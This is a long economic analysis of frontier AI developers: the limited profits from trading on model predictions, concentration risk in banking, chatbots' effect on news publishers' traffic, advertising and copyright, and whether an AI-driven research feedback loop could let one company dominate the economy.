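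Suppose a developer's model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.5 per cent. The share usually moves 2 per cent a day, investors trade $10 billion of it daily, and c is 0.7. Because the price climbs gradually while the developer buys, its average extra cost is two-thirds of the final impact. Ignoring the cost of selling the shares later, its profits would be:

| Amount bought | Price impact | Profit |
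|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.14% | $0.41 million |
| $400 million | 0.28% | $1.25 million |
| $1.28 billion | 0.50% | $2.13 million |
| $2.87 billion | 0.75% | none |

The developer can earn at most $2.13 million from this prediction. At its third-quarter revenue and first-half margins, Anthropic keeps about $45 billion a year after serving costs, resellers and marketing. It would need about 84 such trades every trading day to match that, and few stocks have a trading volume of $10 billion a day.

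Rivals with the same prediction would divide the total profit and also reduce it. If two firms each bought the amount that maximised its own profit, they would earn $1.84 million between them. Four firms would earn $1.26 million in total, or about $0.31 million each. A trading advantage is therefore worth much more to a developer whose model is unique than to one with close competitors.

A developer could also trade with an unreleased model while selling an older one. This would be better than giving up its customers, but delaying a release loses a lot of revenue when new models bring in most of it and rivals catch up within months. Trading would also alarm the banks that buy the developer's software, because they upload confidential takeover plans. Even a suspicion that the developer had traded on those plans could drive the banks to a competitor.

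### What the trading tests found

There is little public evidence that general AI models can beat the market on their own. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology shares in four two-week rounds. Together they lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. But two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck.

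Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran a more careful test. Models may remember old share prices from their training, so Wang in some runs hid which period was being tested, and released each headline only after its original publication time. In 91 runs of six models, none produced statistically significant alpha, which is the return left over after accounting for movements in the whole market and for common investment styles, such as favouring small companies. The shares they chose did no better than shares picked at random from the same sector.

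A better general model may not help much either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) tested frontier models on 416 situations recorded from live cryptocurrency trading and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. Among the live trades, 43 per cent were up at least 3 per cent at some point in the first day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss.

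Any advantage may also fade quickly. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) found that risk-adjusted returns from strategies based on foundation models fell steadily between early 2023 and early 2025. Growing competition or changes in the market could explain the fall. In the theoretical model of *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), mispricing disappears sooner as more AI traders find and trade on the same patterns.

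None of these tests rules out success with a private model, specialist data and good trading software. Trading firms already build their own models and data centres, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, so a developer would face capable competitors. After talks with the asset manager BlackRock in 2015, Google DeepMind worked on AI for trading in a project that involved more than 20 researchers and engineers. The AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but the project faded away. Rumours that other AI companies trade privately remain unconfirmed.

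Trading could also endanger the money a developer needs for research. The fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion in July 2026 after its bets on AI infrastructure and against software companies both failed. Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälytyökalut ovat piensijoittajan ulottuvilla* (2026) attributes the decline to borrowing and concentrated bets, not to trading by AI.

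### When many banks use the same model

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that dependence on a few AI suppliers and increasingly similar trading could add to systemic risk. In 2025 the Bank of England warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit.

Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 2 per cent chance of missing a new kind of fraud. On average, two will miss it, whether or not their systems fail independently. If they do fail independently, there is almost no chance that all 100 lenders will miss it. But if the lenders all rely on one model and share its errors, there is a 2 per cent chance that they all miss it at once, which could cause a crisis.

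The worry in markets is that firms relying on the same model will all buy or sell together. *AI Trading* (2026) gives the example of thousands of systems acting on one model's misreading of an earnings report. The tests suggest that identical trading is not inevitable. In Alpha Arena, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok made 158 under the same instructions. Even two runs of the same model in Wang's study ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. But these differences could disappear when a model makes a systematic error, which is when they would matter most.

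Banks could also lose access to a model altogether, as Fable's customers did for nearly three weeks in the summer. Some banks might not know how much they depend on a model. FIS, which supplies technology to thousands of financial institutions, is building an agent on Claude to investigate money laundering. A small bank could come to rely on Claude through FIS without signing a contract with Anthropic.

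### Rules on critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' dependence on technology suppliers. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical if its failure would disrupt many financial firms and those firms would struggle to replace it. They can then inspect the supplier, recommend changes and fine it for refusing to cooperate. In November 2025 they published their first list of 19 companies, which included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and FIS, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

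If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the supervisors already oversee its supplier, but they may not if it buys directly from Anthropic. The Act also requires banks to plan how they would replace suppliers that support critical work. For a bank that uses Claude to screen payments, a useful plan would include testing another model in advance.

Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but a parliamentary committee complained a year later that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. American regulators can examine some services that outside companies perform for banks, but have no equivalent list of critical technology suppliers.

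## Expansion into news, search and entertainment

An AI developer can enter the news business without buying a newspaper, and without the kind of licence it would need to run a bank or sign an audit. Newspapers pay reporters to gather news, use it to attract readers, and earn money from those readers through advertisements and subscriptions. AI models still do little original reporting, but a developer can take over the readers and the revenue by answering readers' questions itself.

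### Who earns what from one question

Suppose a local newspaper reveals that water bills will rise because the city's pipes are leaking. People who search Google for the reason see a link to the article, often below an AI Overview, which is a summary that Google's AI writes from articles like this one. Many people read the summary without opening the article. If they ask ChatGPT instead, it can look up the article and write an answer, perhaps with a link to the newspaper and an advertisement underneath.

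| Per 10,000 questions | Google without a summary | Google with a summary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to all websites | 6,100 | 3,800 | 500 |
| Newspaper's income | $366 | $228 | $30 |
| Google's income from ads | $200 | $200 | – |
| OpenAI's income from ads | – | – | $35 |

The number of visits from Google and the click rate on its ads (about 2 per 100 searches) come from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen. The other inputs are hypothetical: the newspaper gets half of all visits and earns 12 cents from each, Google earns $1 per ad click, and one in 20 ChatGPT users follows a link. OpenAI's $35 is based on the assumption that $2 billion of annual advertising revenue comes from 1.1 billion people who each ask ten questions a week.

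In this example, the newspaper loses $336 when its readers move from ordinary search to ChatGPT, and OpenAI gains only $35. A developer can therefore harm a publisher a lot while earning little. Google earns the same with or without the summary, but the summary gives people less reason to try ChatGPT. Google has also been adding advertisements to its AI Overviews.

### How many visits publishers lose

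The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 per cent of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

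People clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search when Google showed a summary and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the summary cut clicks by 38 per cent. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Summaries that appeared lower down the page had no effect. People who never saw the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

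PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports that a June revision put the reduction at 39.8 per cent.

Google showed summaries on only about 42 per cent of searches in the experiment, so the overall loss was smaller, at about 15 per cent of total clicks. Summaries have more recently appeared on 62 per cent of American searches, which would mean a loss of about 23 per cent if the effect on each search stayed the same. The experiment covered every kind of website and left out phones, so the loss for news publishers could be quite different. Google also holds back summaries on breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

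Publishers' own figures show bigger falls. Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that page views from Google Search fell 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. But changes in Google's rankings, the news and readers' habits also affect comparisons over time. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025. Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until May 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline.

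Google disputes that it is sending publishers far fewer readers. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year, and that slightly more of them came from people who stayed on the page they visited. Google didn't publish the data behind these claims. Total clicks could hold steady if people searched more often, but Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries didn't make people search more.

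### Chatbots as a source of news

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute found that 10 per cent of people used them for news each week in 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent called them their main source. The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Press Gazette reports that weekly use isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

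Only 9 per cent of people in the countries surveyed use AI chatbots for news, and nearly half of them say they often or always click through to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says that only 4 per cent of active users regularly do so, but that figure is a share of everyone, including people who never use chatbots for news. Users probably exaggerate how often they click through, since Chartbeat's data show that chatbots bring publishers less than 1 per cent of their page views.

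### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, and by October they were running in 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December that the annual rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and then $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

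The $3 billion figure deserves little weight because, as UDN's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* explains, it is extrapolated from revenue on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Even $2 billion is only about 5 per cent of OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue. By comparison, Google's search business took in $198 billion in 2024.

OpenAI has room to grow, as only about 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). People also tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* gives the example of someone comparing project management software who mentions running a small agency and not wanting to pay for guest accounts. An advertiser that offers free guest accounts would pay well to reach that person.

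OpenAI says that one system writes the answer while a separate one chooses the ad, and that the ad never influences the answer. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that in November OpenAI removed a statement from its shopping guide that ChatGPT chooses products independently and that OpenAI's partnerships don't influence those choices. The guide still states that product results aren't ads. The new wording doesn't rule out paying for a better recommendation, though it isn't evidence that anyone can.

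Developers could use market power by biasing answers, which would lower quality while the price stayed at zero. Users' main protection is that they can leave. Anthropic made fun of chatbot advertising in its Super Bowl commercials in early 2026. By mid-February, people were downloading Claude about 225,000 times a day, up from about 63,000 the month before, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. The increase may not have been a reaction to chatbot advertising, since any good Super Bowl commercial might have had the same effect.

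Other developers earn money from their assistants in different ways. Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business customers. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

### Copyright and the price of content

Developers use articles and books both to train models and to look up facts when a user asks a question, and the law may treat the two uses very differently. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. TechCentral.ie's *Setback for Google* reports Szpunar's view that EU law freely permits training on copyrighted text. But a chatbot that retrieves an article to write an answer may infringe the publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or recognisably reuses the article's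 wording.

Copyright doesn't protect facts, so in the water bills example, a chatbot could probably tell people about the leaking pipes as long as it used its own words and respected the paywall. Most readers came for the facts, so copyright gives the newspaper only modest protection. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) says that simple rewording doesn't always remove the need for permission, and that publishers often can't tell whether a chatbot has used their work. The court adviser's opinion isn't binding, but the court usually follows its advisers and will rule in the coming months.

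American judges have disagreed about whether AI developers may train on copyrighted books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because large numbers of AI-written books could hurt the market for the originals. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle its case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

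Paying for content favours the richest developers if the fee is fixed, because a fixed fee, like a training cost, doesn't depend on how many users a developer has. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, could reportedly bring the publisher more than $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, that is about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's current revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. If developers instead paid a small amount each time a model used an article, a start-up with few users would pay very little.

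Content need not cost as much as Anthropic's settlement suggests. Under Alsup's ruling, a newcomer could buy those 500,000 books at $20 each for $10 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of computing power. Chhabria's reasoning would make entry much more expensive, because newcomers might have to negotiate with publishers or risk a lawsuit. Exclusive licences would be worse for competition, because newcomers couldn't buy the content at all.

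### Google's hold over publishers

A newspaper can block OpenAI's software from its site and lose almost no readers, but refusing Google is much harder because many publishers depend on its search engine for readers. The search engine sets Google apart from its rivals more than the quality of its models does. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade people to come to ChatGPT or Claude, whereas Google can show an AI answer to people who are already searching. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports that the European Union ordered Google in July 2026 to share search data with AI rivals. This should narrow the gap somewhat.

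The European Commission opened a formal inquiry into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. Its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes concerns that Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and that its privileged access to their content disadvantages rival AI developers. Google could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual global revenue. The Commission has no deadline for completing the inquiry, according to the Associated Press' *Google facing a new antitrust probe in Europe* (2025).

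The inquiry is still open, and its outcome may depend on an opt-out Google announced in June, which would let publishers keep their content out of AI search without losing their place in ordinary results. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* reports that the Commission asked publishers over the summer whether they would use it. On 29 October, five French trade groups filed a complaint to add evidence to the inquiry. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups have published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures. Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* cites people close to the case who say that traffic generally fell after Google launched the summaries in France on 22 July, but that the size of the drop varied widely between sites.

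The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), an order from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), requires Google to let publishers withhold their content, down to a single page, from both training and AI answers. Google must also credit its sources clearly and show publishers how readers engage with their content in AI answers.

Opting out may do little for a publisher that acts alone. In the example, the newspaper gets 1,900 visits when Google shows a summary. If it opts out but other sites have repeated its story, Google can write much the same summary from those sites. The newspaper would still lose readers to the summary, and would also lose any visits from the summary's links. According to Agarwal and Sen's data, as reported by ProMarket, such links bring about 8 per cent of all clicks, so the newspaper might end up with about 1,750 visits. It would get back to 3,050 only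 if every site with the story opted out. Each publisher therefore has a reason not to opt out, even if all of them would be better off if they all did.

Payment would help more, but regulators have been slower to require it. In January, the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on payment terms (*Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). In August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026).

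Turkey has gone furthest, with its Competition Board ordering Google on 8 October to negotiate in good faith with any news publisher that wants a licence and to set terms by objective criteria. Google had already signed licensing agreements with selected Turkish publishers, some of whom said they had little chance to negotiate and didn't know how Google had worked out the price. *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026), an analysis by the Istanbul law firm BASEAK, adds that the order is temporary and that the Board hasn't yet found that Google broke the law.

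### Video and music

Google's position in video is even stronger because it owns YouTube. According to the Commission, creators who upload videos must let Google use them for AI without payment, and YouTube bars rival developers from training on the same videos, DW reports. Google can therefore train a video model on YouTube's videos and show the results to YouTube's audience.

OpenAI has found entertainment difficult. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in the company and to license more than 200 characters for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the deal fell through. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI can probably sell to programmers for more.

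Record labels have mainly made deals with companies that specialize in AI music. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its competitor Suno a month later. Both labels agreed to license their music in the settlements. A frontier developer could make similar deals, but having a better language model wouldn't give it the rights to famous songs.

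Cheaper production also helps everyone who makes entertainment. If AI cut the cost of an animated film from $100 million to $20 million, Disney would save the money too, and it would still own the characters that people want to see. More films would then compete for viewers' time, which should make famous characters and access to an audience more valuable. Google already has an audience, but OpenAI and Anthropic have neither an audience for entertainment nor famous characters.

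Frontier AI developers have hardly tried to buy media companies. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology, in April 2026. The show is a cheap way to reach investors and engineers, but owning it is very different from owning a studio or a newspaper.

### The range of views people meet

Agarwal and Sen found that AI summaries lead people to visit fewer outside sites, with the top three results losing the most clicks. They did not measure opinions. Someone who reads only a summary depends on Google's choice of sources, and the Turkish Competition Board wasn't satisfied with Google's explanation of how it chooses them. In one sample search, five publishers had reported the same essential facts, but the AI answer cited only some of them. A single search can't show whether Google favours particular outlets or points of view.

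In an experiment that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft reported in 2024, people who researched a disputed topic with a chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search. The effect was larger when the chatbot agreed with them. Participants used the chatbot only briefly, so the experiment can't show whether months of use would change anyone's political views.

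The Decoder warns that, in the longer run, personalised answers could reinforce people's beliefs and fragment public debate, but it also says that chatbots could introduce people to more perspectives. Some users already want more perspectives. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 35 per cent of those who use chatbots for news said they do so to compile stories from different outlets. But if lost traffic puts many of those outlets out of business, chatbots will have fewer original reports to draw on.

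## Whether AI-driven research could let one company dominate the economy

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumour on the podcast *All-In* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker attributed the rumour to "multiple people I trust". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, called it "completely false", and that Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* describes Baker's response as a retraction, though he continued to criticise Amodei's views on regulation.

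The evidence that Amodei said it is therefore second-hand, and the person who relayed it has backed away from the claim. Even on the podcast, Baker said he probably wouldn't bet on the outcome (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*). Amodei later wrote that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, mainly because better models take so much computing power, but he called that very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

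One company could dominate the economy through AI-driven research only if it gained a large lead over its rivals in AI, then ran most other businesses better than their current owners do, and did both before rivals or governments could stop it.

### The research feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra describe what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models than its rivals makes faster progress on its next model, which speeds up work on the one after that. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, the process could accelerate into what the mathematician I.J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Korinek and Vipra think the result would be a large monopoly, provided the difficulty of making further progress does not rise too fast.

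A simple growth equation makes the condition precise:

A′ = cA^φ

In the equation A′ = cA^φ, A is a developer's capability at AI research, A′ is the speed at which it rises, and c is the developer's resources, such as chips and staff. The exponent φ measures how much today's capability helps to produce tomorrow's, after allowing for problems getting harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(φ−1). If two companies have equal resources, the leader's capability grows faster in percentage terms when φ is above 1 and more slowly when φ is below 1.

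Suppose the leader starts at 1.2, the follower at 1, and c is 0.5 a year.

| φ | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Leader's advantage | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 11% | 4.6 months |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 20% | 4.4 months |
| 1.5 | 37.7 | 16.0 | 136% | 4.2 months |

The leader's advantage starts at 20 per cent in every row, and after three years it ranges from 11 to 136 per cent. The lag in months stays constant within each row because two companies with equal resources follow the same path, with one further along it. When φ is 1.5, the leader's percentage advantage keeps growing even though a follower that starts four months behind never falls further back in time. Open models' present lag of about four months is therefore weak evidence against a runaway lead, even if it stays the same for years.

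(With φ at 1.5, the equation predicts infinite capability after about 3.7 years. Something else, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow progress before then.)

Unequal resources can create a large lead without an explosion. If φ is 0.5 and the leader has twice the follower's resources, its capability will approach four times the follower's and stay at that ratio. A developer that earns more from better models can buy more chips, so commercial success could strengthen the loop.

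### What followers learn from the leader

The equation so far leaves out imitation, which has been very important in AI. Suppose that each year the follower closes a share s of the gap by copying the leader's methods, training on its outputs or hiring its staff. The follower's equation becomes:

A_F′ = cA_F^φ + s(A_L − A_F)

A_L and A_F are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. As long as the gap is small, the leader pulls away in percentage terms only if:

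(φ − 1) × g > s

Here g is the leader's growth rate. If φ is 1.5 and s is 0.5, the leader has to grow by more than 100 per cent a year to pull away. In the example its growth rate starts at about 55 per cent, so the follower gains on it at first. After about 20 months the leader's growth rate passes 100 per cent, and whatever lead it still has begins to widen. The two could therefore compete closely for several years before the leader pulls away.

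Secrecy lowers s, since rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. But AI might also raise s. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, ask how long AI would need to work out competitors' most valuable intellectual property. If it needed only a few weeks, a leader could find it very hard to keep its methods secret.

### How much AI speeds up research now

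The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

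According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), researchers estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI's growing role alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, rather than 1.9 times.

METR's estimate is more convincing than a count of lines of code because it measures how good the models became. However, it relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and covers only one developer. A φ above 1 would make growth speed up as capability rises, but a company's growth would also speed up if it added researchers and chips for experiments.

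OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. If rivals use AI in the same way, they may all move faster together. But if they all improve twice as fast, a developer four months behind will trail by as much progress as one eight months behind did before.

The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. METR lists three that finished training between July and October, and rivals can't distil any of them.

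Anthropic's own evidence, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, gives more detail about which parts of research AI can do:

- Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- When asked to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.
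- In a safety experiment, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost to weak supervision in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The supervision result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

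Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which judged the suggestions and could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

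### Chips, experiments and human review

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found in the models. In March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the time of METR's investigation, users of the best internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times on average, mostly in informal polls and interviews. People may well exaggerate such gains, as Anthropic acknowledges.

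The estimates could also be roughly right and still produce a much smaller overall effect. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the total speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

f is the share of the job that speeds up and k is how much faster it gets. If half of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job becomes about 1.85 times as fast. That is close to METR's 1.9, though the two figures measure different things and the match may be a coincidence. Making the first half infinitely fast would raise the total only to 2.

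The slow half might include waiting for a large training run to finish or for chips to become available. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck. It now uses Claude to check every proposed change, and calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This finding makes it less likely that the acceleration will stop at a factor of two, although a bottleneck can be hard to see until everything around it speeds up.

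Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, computing power, or the speed of finding more efficient ways to use it, would determine how fast research progressed. The developer that started with the best model might then not win. Google designs its own chips and has a far larger business than Anthropic to pay for them, so it could start a few months behind but run many more experiments.

### "Closing the loop"

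Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for a future stage in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. It gives no date for that stage and says it may never come. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

As Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in thezvi, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale presents closing the loop on AI-driven research as the company's core business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies can be sued for leaving risks out of a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to be the only company capable of closing the loop.

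### Why companies stop growing

If one developer got far ahead, it could still rent its model to everyone else, as it does now. To replace those customers, it would have to do their work itself for less than it would cost to get that work done by trading with them.

The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why companies exist and why they don't grow forever. Buying in a market costs more than the price, because the buyer must also find a supplier, negotiate a contract and make sure the supplier keeps to it. A company avoids these costs by having its own staff do the work. But as it grows, its managers have more to coordinate and make more mistakes. It stops growing when organising one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from somebody else.

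Suppose that using the market costs a company $50 per task. Organising the first task internally costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. The company will do 5,000 tasks itself, because the next one would cost more than $50 to organise. If AI managers cut each of those internal costs by 90%, it will do 50,000. But AI agents might also find suppliers and negotiate contracts. If they cut the cost of using the market to $5, the company will go back to doing 5,000 tasks itself.

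AI therefore makes companies larger only if it lowers costs inside them more than it lowers costs between them. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an online essay about the August dispute, predicts that fast-working agents will remove much of Coase's limit. One reader replied that speed also makes it easier for companies to deal with each other. The reader's stronger argument was that copies of one AI can probably coordinate better with each other than with another developer's AI, because they can trust one another or delegate to more copies. That advantage would lower only the costs inside a company.

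Copying also changes how a company can use expertise. A law firm protects its best partner's time by having junior lawyers handle routine questions and refer only the hard ones to the partner. Chatterji and colleagues explain that much of a company's hierarchy exists to protect experts' time in this way. If the partner were an AI, the firm could run a thousand more copies of it. All the copies could share whatever one learned in training through the model's weights, even if nobody could put it into words.

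Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, don't conclude that companies will necessarily grow. One reason to own a supplier is the risk that the supplier will exploit a gap in the contract, and they think AI could make that risk less relevant. They also mention a prediction, made by Sam Altman and others, that one person with AI agents could soon build a company worth $1 billion. Such a company would buy nearly everything it needs from outside suppliers.

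### What other companies would still have

#### Copies of the same model

The biggest weakness in the argument about copies is that customers can run them too. A bank or manufacturer that rents 10,000 copies of Claude gets 10,000 agents that work well together. Anthropic would have an advantage over these customers only if it kept a much better model for itself and no rival could offer them something nearly as good.

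#### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. Chatterji and colleagues retell a story from 1985, when engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita couldn't get a home bread machine to knead properly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed a particular way of stretching and twisting the dough. Building that motion into the machine then took a year.

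A smarter AI could have shortened the year, but it would still have needed to watch the baker. Once one copy had seen the technique, every copy could use it, which is an advantage over human apprentices. But the baker would have less reason to cooperate if the visitor planned to take over the hotel. Chatterji and colleagues accept that a sufficiently powerful AI planner might make companies obsolete, but they add that the best way to divide scarce resources among people who want different things is very hard to calculate, perhaps even for highly advanced systems.

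#### Physical work

A company that led in AI-driven research would still depend on physical work and on assets that other people own. If design, paperwork and management make up 30 per cent of the cost of a house, AI that did them for free would make the house at most 30 per cent cheaper, unless it also improved the building work. The builder would still have to pay the owners of land, cement works and cranes.

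Drug companies would face a different delay, because even a very capable AI would have to wait decades to learn what a medicine does over decades of use. Anthropic makes this point itself, although it also expects robotics to improve soon after AI can build its own successors. Robots would reduce the need for human labour, but not for land, energy or the factories that make robots. A developer would have to buy or build those, probably while still spending heavily on chips.

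#### Liability

A company that owned every business would be liable for all of their accidents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 businesses, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance each year of causing damage that exceeds the business's value. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 63 per cent. The company would have to use its other 999 businesses to pay for the excess damage, whereas if the businesses were separate companies, the others would normally owe nothing when one went bankrupt.

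This is a good reason to put businesses in separate legal entities but a weaker reason for them to have separate owners, because a parent company can hold each business in its own subsidiary and courts usually respect the separation. Rules on independence are harder to get around, since a company can't audit itself or represent both sides in a lawsuit.

#### Gains from trade

A developer might leave work to others even if its AI did everything better. Suppose an hour on a set of chips can produce drug research worth $1,000, or do accounts that a human bookkeeper would do for $300. Using the chips for the accounts would save $300 but give up $1,000 of research, so the developer would do better to hire the bookkeeper. This is comparative advantage, which also explains why countries trade even when one is more productive at everything.

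The argument holds only while computing power is scarce. If chips became so plentiful that an extra hour of research was worth only $50, the developer would do the accounts itself. Anthropic had to buy extra capacity at high prices in the third quarter of 2026, so for now its chips have plenty of other uses.

These obstacles make it very unlikely that one company will literally become the only one, but they do much less to prevent a developer from dominating customers it doesn't own. Chatterji and colleagues expect that a small group controlling advanced AI would raise costs and reduce profits for the companies that use it. A developer far ahead of its rivals could leave farms, banks and builders under other owners and charge each of them most of the value AI adds to their business.

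### The escape-velocity argument

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation* is mostly about whether anyone could stop a company from dominating the economy through AI-driven research. The essay weighs the company's power and growth rate against the strength of its possible opponents and their willingness to unite. The company reaches "escape velocity" if it becomes too powerful to stop before its opponents notice the threat and act together.

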